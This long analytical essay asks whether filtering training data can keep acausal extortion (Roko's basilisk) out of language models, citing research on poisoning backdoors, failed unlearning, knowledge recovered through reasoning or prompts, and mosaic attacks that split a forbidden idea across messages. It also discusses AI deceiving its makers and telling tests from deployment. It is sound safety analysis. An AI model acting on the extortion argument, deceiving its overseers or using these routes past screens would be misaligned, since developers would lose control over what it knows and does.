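Authors can try to make a document easier for AI developers to find and leave out of their training data by adding a canary string, which is a long, unique code. Searching for an exact code takes little compute and produces practically no false positives.

The weakness of canary strings is their coverage. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a LessWrong post, objects that they depend on the discretion of individual authors and that few people know about them. They also miss retellings, because a journalist who explains Roko's argument in her own words has no reason to copy a string of random characters from the bottom of the original.

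Some people who follow the subject think AI laboratories mostly ignore the strings. Others guess that many laboratories try to honour them, but find it harder than it sounds and sometimes get it wrong. A laboratory that ignores a string now could still use it to filter the document later. However, an author who trusts the string might publish something she would otherwise have kept to herself, and strings on texts about acausal extortion would also make those texts easier to find for anyone who wants to fine-tune a model on them.

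The LessWrong post proposes a much blunter filter. An AI that deceives its makers would need to know how developers train models, how they test for deception and how to tell a test from real use, so the post recommends leaving documents that teach these things out of the training data. The simplest version drops LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, other major sites for alignment discussion and the machine-learning papers on arXiv, a server for research preprints. The post's guess is that removing LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the arXiv papers would get rid of about 80% of the offending material.

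LessWrong and the Alignment Forum also carry much of the writing on acausal extortion, so a developer who followed this advice would remove a lot of it without targeting it. If the 80% guess held for this subject too, 100 of the 500 explicit documents would remain, 20 times as many as the classifier missed. These would include magazine articles and retellings for a general audience, which state the idea simply.

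One commenter thought that removing entire sites was too crude to help much and suggested having GPT-4 search the corpus for a few narrow topics instead. The post's author agreed that the proposal was the broadest and crudest version that would work and that more targeted ones were possible. Another commenter wanted a benchmark for how much a model knows about alignment. A developer would need a similar benchmark for acausal extortion before claiming to have removed that knowledge from a model.

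The post also responds to the objection that AI systems can't help with alignment research if they have never read any. It suggests that developers could pretrain a model without this material, check that the model is safe, and only then fine-tune it on alignment research under close supervision. Developers could do the same with acausal reasoning, which might partly satisfy Wei Dai, who wants AI systems to help with the subject. But the fine-tuned model would then know about the threats, so it would need some protection other than ignorance.

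### Could five documents teach the idea?

Most facts must appear many times in a language model's training data before the model learns them. Lu and Zhang (2026) measured this in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, a study of training with less precise arithmetic. They invented 20,000 people, wrote short biographies with six facts about each, such as birth city and employer, and mixed these into ordinary web pages. Some people appeared once and others up to 256 times. The model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures.

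*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports slower learning in models with 360 million weights, roughly eight times as many as Lu and Zhang's. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about fictitious facts rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

On these figures, the 5 documents that the classifier missed would teach the model almost nothing, while all 500 would probably teach it the idea. The 100 left after removing whole sites fall in between. But the number of documents can differ from the number of exposures. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* notes that studies of real corpora find slower learning, possibly because their counts include pages that mention a person without stating the fact in question. Similarly, a thousand jokes about the basilisk might rarely state the argument. A long discussion, however,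 can state it several times, and a developer who trains on the same corpus four times turns 5 documents into 20 exposures.

Both experiments used tiny models, and bigger ones learn rarer things. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Some topics had millions of scholarly works and some had fewer than 50. For 16 of the models, they fitted the formula

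quality = σ(α·log₁₀P + β·log₁₀S + γ),

where P is the number of weights, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ squeezes the result into a range from 0 to 1. The Greek letters inside the brackets are constants that they estimated from the data. These two quantities alone explained about 60% of the variation in quality.

In three of the four model families, a model with ten times as many weights scored 0.22 to 0.24 higher. A topic with ten times as many works scored only about 0.08 higher. Taken at face value, a tenfold increase in model size makes up for a topic being several hundred times rarer. This estimate is very rough, because the two slopes come from separate fits and concern academic references. It still suggests that the same number of leftover documents might be harmless in a model with 42 million weights but not in one with a trillion.

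The small share of the corpus that discusses acausal extortion is little reassurance either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden reaction to some trigger in its input. This held for every model from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the corpus. However, an attacker writes those documents to teach one simple association, which is different from learning an argument about distant blackmailers.

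In one respect, acausal extortion may be easier for a model to learn than the facts in Lu and Zhang's biographies of invented people. Nothing else in the corpus helps a model guess where an invented person was born, but related documents could help it learn an argument. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) found that models could learn an odd English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from related constructions even when the training text contained no examples of it. Similarly, a model given a few explicit documents about acausal extortion would also have read thousands about blackmail and prediction. I would guess that it needs fewer exposures than the biographies suggest, but a fairly inexpensive experiment could settle this by filtering a corpus and putting back 5, 20 or 100 of the documents.

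### A short argument and a large body of facts

The WMDP forget set for biology contains about 150 million tokens. Someone could set out an extortion argument in an essay of 3,000 tokens, about 1/50,000 of that length. The essay can be short because it relies on what the reader already knows. A biology paper also relies on background knowledge, but it reports results that are in neither that background nor the other papers.

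If a filter misses 1% of the biology papers, the model could learn roughly 1% of the facts, but a single missed extortion essay may contain the whole argument.

It also weakens the data bottleneck, which is the difficulty of assembling good training text. O'Brien and colleagues hoped this difficulty would slow an attacker down. Training on the essay a hundred times would use 300,000 tokens, about 0.1% of the text in their fine-tuning attack. Their attack took 17 hours on two chips, so this one would take about a minute on the same hardware. Exposures during fine-tuning may not work like exposures spread through pretraining, and a hundred might be too few or far too many. But the estimate would have to be a thousand times too low before the two attacks needed similar amounts of text.

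Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a reason why facts and reasoning might respond differently to removal. No one can deduce a university's founding year from general knowledge, so a model has to store it. If about 500 years are plausible, that takes log₂500, or about 9 bits. Reasoning skill, however, can be compressed, so developers keep finding ways to fit more of it into the same number of weights.

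He tested this with 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Among 100 models with public weights, released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models were hardly better than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, which he couldn't distinguish from zero. If factual knowledge had improved at the rate he assumes for reasoning benchmarks, the gain would have been about 1.29 points a month. Letting a model reason before it answered helped a little on average but not with the most obscure questions. This is a preprint by a single author, and the questions were chosen so that reasoning alone couldn't answer them, but the difference between the two rates is large.

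Filtering out facts removes something that better reasoning can't easily replace. For example, a model that never read about Roko's post couldn't deduce that it appeared in July 2010. But a model could work out the post's argument by reasoning, and following that argument, unlike knowing the date, might make a target vulnerable to extortion.

The filtering papers' descriptions of their targets show the same difference. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to suit knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. Explicit writing on acausal extortion fits that description, but it contains little precise detail to lose. Glarou and Jaggi say filtering is useful in "knowledge-intensive domains" and define a target capability as one that a model can acquire only through exposure to text from the target domain. By that definition, medicine qualifies but acausal extortion may not, because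 someone first had to think of it without reading about it.

However, if Yudkowsky is right that a target would need very strong knowledge of its blackmailer, the few pages are harmless and the danger lies in a large body of detail about a particular agent. That detail would be hard to compress and impossible to guess, like the facts in WMDP. But it isn't in the training corpus, so a filter can't remove it. A model would have to acquire it later, by inference or discovery, and the filter would have removed only the part that was easy to supply.

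### Hacking as an intermediate case

Cybersecurity depends partly on facts, such as which version of a program contains which flaw. Finding a new flaw depends more on reading code carefully, and exploiting it takes a lot of ordinary programming. If general ability lets a model recover removed skills but not removed facts, we would expect to see this in hacking.

Anthropic has described hacking skills emerging from more general training. Its Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that in April 2026 the company released it only to selected organisations. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks, and its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. In the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, Anthropic similarly wrote that any cyber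 skill "likely emerges from its general capabilities".

In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it intentionally avoided training Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) on cyber tasks, but that the model still improved substantially at them because it became more capable in general. The model came close to the company's stronger Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remained well behind at exploiting them. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave it stronger cyber safeguards than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and kept most other safeguards similar.

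The blogger beren (2026) doubted the account of Mythos in *Thoughts on Claude Mythos*, suspecting that explicit reinforcement learning was behind the jump in hacking ability and noting that Anthropic's framing encouraged readers to credit a research breakthrough or a new era of pretraining. Outsiders can't check what tasks the company used. Avoiding cyber tasks is also a weaker measure than filtering, because a model that never practised hacking may still have read a great deal about it. The account is therefore evidence that general ability can make up for missing practice, but not that it can make up for missing text.

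Anthropic has also tried to reduce cyber capabilities directly. In its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company says it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" them during training. ITPro took this to mean that Anthropic had actively reduced them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model better than Opus 4.6 in general but similar on cyber. That result is consistent with modest success, but a single comparison between two models can't show that the experiment caused it.

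The gap between Opus 5's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them might mean that some parts of a skill need specific practice, or only that Mythos 5 is the stronger model. If the first explanation is right, the same could be true of acausal extortion. General reasoning might be enough for a model to notice that a distant agent could make threats, but not to work out any particular threat in detail. A developer could then filter out every document that explicitly discusses acausal extortion, keep improving its models at mathematics and strategy, and find that a later model notices the possibility anyway.

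## Recovering removed ideas by inference or from the prompt

A filter that removes every explanation of Roko's basilisk may still leave documents that hint at the argument without stating it, such as a forum thread about a banned topic, a moderator's remark about frightened new users, or a reader's complaint about a magazine article on the affair. Even without being fine-tuned on the missing subject, a model might piece these hints together during training, work the idea out from subjects that the developer left in, or read about it in a prompt.

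### Piecing hints together

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can combine scattered hints. They were concerned about dangerous knowledge that a developer has cut from the training data, but they used harmless puzzles. In one, they gave code names to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They called Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on thousands of statements about its distance and direction from other cities. Those cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that no close neighbour would reveal the answer, and the researchers added random errors to the distances.

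They then asked the model what City 50337 was. The prompt contained none of the distances, and the model had to answer without first reasoning in writing. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. The model could also use what it had inferred. When the researchers asked about typical food and offered dishes from neighbouring countries as alternatives, it gave the right dish a probability of 57% on average.

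Other puzzles were harder. In one, the model trained on single inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions, each labelled with a random string of letters. It could often write a simple rule such as x + 14, but it struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition. It did poorly, though better than the baseline, when the examples came from two functions and the text neither named them nor mentioned that there were two. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four puzzles that both models attempted. The researchers still thought that models of the time were unlikely to manage such inferences where safety was at stake, because the hidden facts would be much more complex.

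The puzzle with two unnamed functions is probably the closest to acausal extortion. The city puzzle only requires the model to attach a new label to a place covered in its training data, and the label is a cue that there is something to work out. A filtered corpus has no such label, and the model would have to build the argument from its parts without any cue to try. The leftover jokes and complaints might teach it that some people fear an idea, but not what the idea is.

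In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) studied a mixed case, where the model learns a general description in training and later sees an example in its prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots: Pangolin, which always answers in German; Albatross, which gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The descriptions included no sample conversations. They then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one of these patterns, and asked for its name.

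After German replies, GPT-4o became more likely to call itself Pangolin. It mostly failed with the other two names, and seeing Axolotl's kind of reply made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. The smaller GPT-4o mini did poorly on all three. An AI model with fragments of theory from its training might similarly recognise a case of acausal extortion, but these results suggest that it would often fail to. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old by 2026 standards, so their failures are weak evidence about the best current models.

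### Facts that follow from other facts

A model can sometimes deduce a removed fact from facts that it still knows. Suppose a developer makes a model forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone with access to the model can work out the rest. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use the term "deep unlearning" for removal that also prevents such deductions. Let K be the facts a model knows, U the facts that unlearning removes, and R a set of rules for deducing one fact from others. Write Ω(K∖U, R) for everything that follows from the remaining facts. Then the model has deeply unlearned a fact k if

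k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R).

Researchers taught four language models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. They then used four unlearning methods to try to make each model forget 55 of the relationships, one at a time. For each relationship, they worked out sets of facts whose removal would be just enough to prevent it from being deduced from the remaining facts. A method had to remove most of one such set (recall) while keeping most of the other facts (accuracy).

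No method scored 0.8 on both measures with any of the models. Training Llama 2 backwards on the relationship to forget came closest, removing about 75% of the necessary facts when the model kept at least 80% of the others. Fully forgetting one relationship could require removing more than ten facts. The methods worked better on the two larger models, and they damaged knowledge of other family relationships more than knowledge of birthplaces and jobs.

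In this experiment, a program rather than the models applied the rules to whatever facts were left, so the results show what somebody could deduce, not what the models would. The facts were also new to the models, which Deeb and Roger found can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) worked with larger models and with facts about Harry Potter that the models had learned in pretraining. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it knows who their parents are. For each of 100 such facts, the researchers searched the model's knowledge for chains of other facts that imply it. Removing any one fact from a chain breaks it, so they looked for the minimum cut, the set of facts that would be easiest to remove and would break every chain they had found. They used the model's confidence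 in a fact as a measure of how hard it would be to remove.

The table gives their results for one unlearning method on Gemma 4, a public Google model with 31 billion weights. A score of 1 in the second column would mean unlearning had broken every chain in the test.

| Facts removed | Chains broken or weakened | Nearby facts unchanged | Score on a reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
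| Target facts only | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

Removing all the supporting facts worked, but it destroyed most of what the model knew about the surrounding characters. With two other methods, removing them all reduced the scores for nearby knowledge and reasoning to zero. The minimum cut did much less damage but left many chains usable. The tradeoff was better on Qwen3.5-27B, the other model tested, where the same method scored 0.88 for the chains and 0.89 for the nearby facts.

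The approach also became less effective as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score for breaking chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, possibly because the search missed more of the chains. This score, too, measures whether the supporting facts survive, not whether the model would use them. But some other tests have found that indirect questions bring removed facts back. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes piecing a removed fact together in this way, and *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that questions requiring several steps of reasoning sometimes recover a fact more easily than direct questions do.

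### When a model reasons before it answers

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and unlearning can remove information from the answer without removing it from the reasoning. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied the unlearning method RMU to small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The method appeared to work when judged by the models' final answers to the WMDP questions about weapons knowledge. But when another model read the reasoning, in 19.7% of cases it found relevant information, such as a correct reason to rule out one of the options or a hint at the right answer.

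That figure includes fairly mild leaks, since any relevant fact or inference counted, and about four fifths of the reasoning contained nothing useful. The researchers tried making the model skip its reasoning and discouraging words such as "wait", which often introduce second thoughts, but sensitive information still leaked. RMU also made the model worse at difficult mathematics and science questions. Another unlearning method, NPO, reduced its score on those questions to zero.

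*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tested whether a model can recognize a forgotten person without seeing the name. The model was given a description of "the subject", taken from Wikipedia, and asked which of several other facts was about the same person. After unlearning, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B named well-known people it had supposedly forgotten in over 74% of its chains of reasoning. It never named obscure people, but it still chose the right fact about them 60 to 90% of the time. Llama 3, which wasn't built for long reasoning, produced far fewer names, but Maharjan and Liu attribute this to severe damage to the whole model.

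A developer who tests for knowledge of acausal extortion by asking about "Roko's basilisk" could be misled in the same way. The model might not recognise the name but still recognise a description of a future AI that punishes people who didn't help to build it.

These results need some care, because *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) warns that other factors can confound measurements of unlearning in reasoning models. The knowledge was probably still in the weights, as the fine-tuning experiments suggest, and reasoning gave the model another way to reach it, so the experiments don't show a model discovering anything new. Long reasoning could help an unlearned model either remember acausal extortion or work it out again, but a filtered model could only work it out, because the knowledge was never in its weights.

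### From game theory to extortion in four premises

How hard would it be to work out? The shortest argument that leads from ordinary game theory to acausal extortion seems to need four premises:

1. Agents can predict one another. People do this whenever they guess how a friend will take bad news.
2. Similar agents choose alike. Two copies of a program that receive the same input normally produce the same output.
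3. Predicted responses shape what others do. A burglar who expects a dog to bark tries the next house.
4. Threats exploit predicted responses. A blackmailer looks for somebody who will pay.

An example with Alice and Bob, who live at different times, shows how the premises fit together. Alice has to follow Bob's reasoning to predict what he would do, so the Bob she imagines reaches the same decision as the real Bob, much as the two copies did in the prisoner's dilemma. Her prediction affects whether she leaves him the money. Bob understands all this, so he seems to do best by being the sort of agent who would punish her for keeping it. Alice is under threat because she can work that out too.

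A developer who wanted to block this argument would look for something like Wang, Niu and colleagues' minimum cut, meaning the premise whose removal would do the least damage to the model's other abilities. Three of the four premises are clearly too useful to remove. A model that couldn't predict people would be useless for writing a tactful email or negotiating a contract. A model that didn't understand how predictions affect behaviour couldn't explain prices, insurance or why drivers slow down near speed cameras. A model that didn't understand threats couldn't tell a frightened user that an email demanding bitcoin is a common scam.

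Losing the premise that similar agents choose alike would matter to developers, who increasingly run several copies of one model on the same job, even though most users never ask about copies. A copy that checks another's work should know that it may make the same mistake, and a copy choosing which part of the job to start on should expect the others to choose the same part. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has reasoned about a copy of itself, though it had read about the idea. The premise is also close to common sense. Programmers know it, and a model could probably infer it from the code in its training data.

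The premise becomes dangerous when a model treats it as a reason to act, a step that causal decision theory (CDT) rejects. A developer could therefore leave the knowledge in place and train the model to follow CDT. This would protect the model from distant agents that its actions can't affect, but it wouldn't protect Alice from Bob. Bob lives later, so her money reaches him, and a CDT agent has an ordinary causal reason to pay if it expects to be punished for refusing. In their case, Bob is the one using the unusual reasoning, and Alice's developers have no control over him.

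*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes the same difficulty with a simpler example. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger completely, the model still needs "big", "striped" and "cat" for other purposes, and anyone can combine them to recreate the concept. Removing "striped" as well would prevent this, but it would also remove the model's understanding of zebras. The paper adds that it is often hard to tell in advance what a model could infer from a set of harmless facts.

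A model could infer from the four premises only that acausal extortion is possible, not which distant agent to worry about, what that agent wants or how it makes decisions. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth had enough information about a blackmailer to be vulnerable, and a model that had just rediscovered the basic idea would have no more information than people do. In the simple model of when a threat is worthwhile, rediscovery would raise m, the probability that the target works out the whole threat, but perhaps not by much.

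An experiment that nobody appears to have run could measure how many hints a filtered model needs to infer the idea of acausal extortion. Researchers could give the model a series of game theory problems that introduce one premise at a time, then ask what a hostile agent might do in the last one. Comparing the number of hints it needed with the number needed by an unfiltered model of the same size would roughly measure the filter's effect.

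### Whether delay is worth having

If the premises must be kept, a capable enough system may infer the idea from them on its own, just as Yudkowsky expects an advanced AI to encounter the question of aliens. On this view, filtering only affects when the model has the idea.

Having all the premises is different from drawing the conclusion, and human history suggests that the delay between the two could be long. The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, when game theorists already knew a great deal about threats, but Roko didn't post his argument until 2010. Others may have thought of it earlier and kept quiet, and few people in those decades were thinking about machines that could predict them. An AI system might also be much quicker, since a company can run millions of copies and only one has to make the connection.

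Delay has some value even if the model eventually works out the argument itself. Developers could use the time to decide what should count as extortion and to train a policy of refusing it. Kokotajlo's work on commitment races suggests they shouldn't rush this. A model that can discover the argument unaided may also be better at finding its flaws than a weaker model that read it on a forum. This matters most for bluffs, which exploit a partial understanding. A filter might keep a model from learning the argument until it can understand it more fully.

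Removal would be most dependable in weaker models, but they may not need the protection. If Raemon is right that a serious deal with a distant AI requires an enormous brain, then a model too weak to invent the argument is probably too weak to be threatened by it. Developers also wouldn't know when a model had worked out the idea for itself. A model that reads about the basilisk in training can be tested on it before release, but one that works it out halfway through a long task may do so when nobody is watching, and without having read any of the rebuttals.

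I think a delay is worth having if it has few drawbacks and the developers use it to prepare. It would be a poor reason to remove large parts of decision theory, because a model without them would probably handle the idea badly on encountering it. A model that can look things up may also find the idea without having to work it out.

### Supplying the idea in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on biology that they supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 paper abstracts from the WMDP forget set. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Models saw only the question in the closed-book version of the test, and both the question and the abstract in the open-book version.

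The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as the unfiltered model did. The filter had removed dangerous biology from their training data, but they had learned enough ordinary biology to use the information the test supplied. A leading model of 2026 would presumably need even less help than these small ones did.

The open-book test was easy in one respect, because the abstract contained the answer. Scattered hints are much harder to use. Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of their training examples into the prompt, and GPT-3.5 did worse than when it had trained on thousands of them, though they didn't let it reason about the examples first. A filtered model might therefore fail to work out the basilisk argument from a thread full of jokes about it, but could probably learn it from a three-paragraph encyclopaedia summary.

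O'Brien and colleagues had better results with circuit breaking, the unlearning method they compared with filtering. Models with circuit breaking, including those also trained on filtered data, resisted giving the right answer even when the prompt included the abstract. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

*UnUnlearning* presents the general argument and reports no experiments. Its name refers to putting unlearned knowledge back through the prompt. Write X for the removed material, M for the original model and M′ for the model after unlearning. The claim is that, with a suitable prompt,

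M′(prompt + X) ≈ M(X),

so the unlearned model behaves roughly as the original did. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a model that has never seen the word "bomb". A user can describe a substance with the right properties under another name, and the model may work out a recipe from the chemistry it still knows. Better unlearning can't prevent this. The best possible result of unlearning is a model that never trained on the material, and such a model can still learn from its prompt.

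O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find dangerous biological information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model may add little. This reassurance doesn't carry over to acausal extortion. The worry in biology is what a user will do with the model's help. With acausal extortion, the worry is how the idea will affect the model, so it makes no difference that the user could have found the page alone.

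### A model that browses and talks to others

A chatbot with no internet access would see the idea only when a user brought it up, but a model that browses the web could meet it by chance. If one in a million of the pages it opens explains acausal extortion, as in the earlier example, and it opens 100 pages per task, then about one task in 10,000 would include such a page. For a company running a million tasks a day, that is about 100 tasks a day. These numbers are invented, and pages about game theory or AI would be much more likely to explain the idea than pages about cookery. But a removal that depends on the model never seeing the idea would fail somewhere almost at once.

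Each of these exposures ends with the session because the model's weights don't change, unless the model has saved notes for later use or the company trains its next model on the transcripts. A distant threatener might gain little from influencing one session in 10,000. It would gain more if the model in that session had real authority, such as one helping to design its successor or negotiate for a government. Developers could limit browsing in those jobs.

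Users would also bring up the subject. Some would be the frightened people Raemon describes, who would probably paste in the argument and ask whether it was true. A filtered model would then first encounter acausal extortion in the words of someone who believes it, without having been trained on the many replies explaining why it fails. It could still reason about the argument, and a strong model might reason well. But a model trained on the whole debate would be more likely to help both the user and itself.

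Other AI agents are another likely source of the removed idea. A company can filter its own model's training data, but that model may negotiate with an agent from a company that didn't. If the other agent threatens to do something unless it gets what it wants, this is ordinary blackmail, and a policy of refusing threats would apply. But the agent might also mention, without threatening anyone, that some distant intelligence rewards and punishes agents according to their choices. This would introduce the filtered model to the idea, much as Roko's post introduced it to LessWrong readers.

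Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to screen what goes into a model and what comes out. For acausal extortion, a small classifier could check web pages and messages before the main model sees them. The classifier would need to recognise the subject, but it wouldn't reason about distant agents or have anything to offer them, so the knowledge should be safe there. Developers could also switch the screen off for a supervised research session. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that a company could give its model access to a sensitive biology database only when the model is working for trusted users. The model could then help with the kind of research Wei Dai wants, and its weights would be unchanged afterwards.

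Screening also has weaknesses. Shumailov and colleagues point out that whether a text is harmful often depends on its context, and that a refusal can reveal which information matters. A model that kept finding gaps in the pages it opened might try to work out what they had in common, like the AI that read *True Names* and noticed its own blind spot. Shumailov and colleagues also mention mosaic attacks, in which someone splits a forbidden request into harmless pieces. Acausal extortion is easy to split this way, because each of its four premises could arrive in a separate message that wouldn't trigger a screen for the subject.

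## What removal does to the model's behaviour

Filters and screens will sometimes fail, and a model may then encounter acausal extortion for the first time in the middle of a task. Its response depends on its disposition as well as its knowledge. Most LessWrong users who read Roko's argument rejected it, and a model might do the same, or it might give in to the first version it encounters.

| | Would refuse a threat | Would give in to a threat |
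|---|---|---|
| Knows about acausal extortion | Understands the threat and ignores it | Vulnerable now |
| Doesn't know about it | Safe, and still safe if it learns | Safe until it learns |

A developer who removes the text and then tests only for knowledge of the subject won't find out which of the two models they have built, because neither can answer the questions.

Removing text may also change how a model tends to behave. Its behaviour could improve if models imitate the badly behaved AI systems they read about, but it could worsen if a model needs to know something about bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. Researchers have found evidence for both effects, though in experiments on other subjects.

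### Filtering out text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about misbehaving AI makes a model misbehave. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text after a blocklist had removed about 9% of it. The blocklist caught any document that mentioned terms such as Skynet, OpenAI or large language models, and any that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills".

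The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. These documents made up about 1% of each model's training data. The systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The misalignment rate is how often a model picked the bad option. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios, and the researchers held back another 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to scenarios the documents didn't cover. Finally, all four models went through the same post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

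| Training text | Covered scenarios, before post-training | Held-back scenarios, before post-training | Covered scenarios, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Examples of bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Examples of good AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Filtering lowered the misalignment rate by 14 percentage points before post-training but only 4 points after it. With a prompt describing the model as an AI assistant, the reduction after post-training was about 10 points. Adding good examples lowered the rate by 36 points before post-training and 22 after it. Combining the two methods worked about as well as adding good examples alone.

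Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily correct behaviour that a model has seen a lot of. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the rate of bad behaviour after post-training was about 45%, well above the ordinary model's. Whether such examples help or hurt therefore seems to depend on when they are added.

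The filtered model also did worse than the ordinary one on a test of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy that the researchers gave before post-training. They think it had learned little about how an AI system should behave, so its answers were closer to chance. A model trained on no text about a situation may have no particular disposition towards it, good or bad.

These results are the best direct evidence that filtering can improve behaviour, but the models only picked one of two printed options, which is very different from acting under pressure. The researchers trained one model on each mixture, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. They also left out reinforcement learning, which companies now use heavily.

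Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions left the misalignment rates roughly where they were after post-training. An earlier draft reported that the rates drifted back, but the larger test did not confirm this. However, after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about sport, all four models began giving extreme answers on unrelated subjects, and none of the four mixtures gave consistent protection. Later training can therefore undo a good disposition, much as removed knowledge can return.

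### Can a model refuse what it has never read about?

One objection to filtering is that a model that hasn't learned about an attack can't recognise it. Some experiments on toxic language support this objection.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion weights on clean web text and varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including an instruction in the prompt, preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers) and steering (which pushes the model's activations away from toxicity while it writes). The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on one of their two tests.

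| Treatment | Model trained on clean text | Model trained with 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32 | 29 |
| Preference training | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic at first than the model that wasn't, but less toxic after every treatment. The researchers' explanation is that a model needs many examples before it represents toxicity separately from other ideas. If it represents toxicity together with another idea, suppressing toxicity disturbs that idea too. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly better from the activations of a model trained on 4chan.

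Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general command of language more than the clean model's, so its score of 3 looks better than it is. Weak steering barely damaged either model. The gains also shrank under most treatments once toxic text went much above 10%.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers. With strong steering, 92 attacks (46%) succeeded against the clean model and 77 (38.5%) against the other model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

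*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of open problems, summarises the wider evidence that harmful pretraining data sometimes improves a system's safety and sometimes worsens it.

The toxicity result may not apply to acausal extortion. Toxic language made up a tenth of the text in the successful mixture, whereas explicit extortion arguments might be one document in a million. Even an unfiltered model may understand them only vaguely. If recognising a threat takes as many examples as recognising toxic language, an unfiltered corpus won't contain enough of them, and developers would have to write the examples themselves.

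Rathi and Radford tested the objection on knowledge rather than tone. They took their 1.8-billion-weight chat models, some of which had learned almost no medicine because of filtering, and trained them to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model whose medical words had been blanked out did this best. It refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with the loss masked on those words, but without blanking them, refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

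So a model can sometimes learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford think this is because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It can detect that "catheter" is an unfamiliar word without understanding a question about catheters. Toxicity is harder to recognise because a toxic sentence can consist entirely of familiar words.

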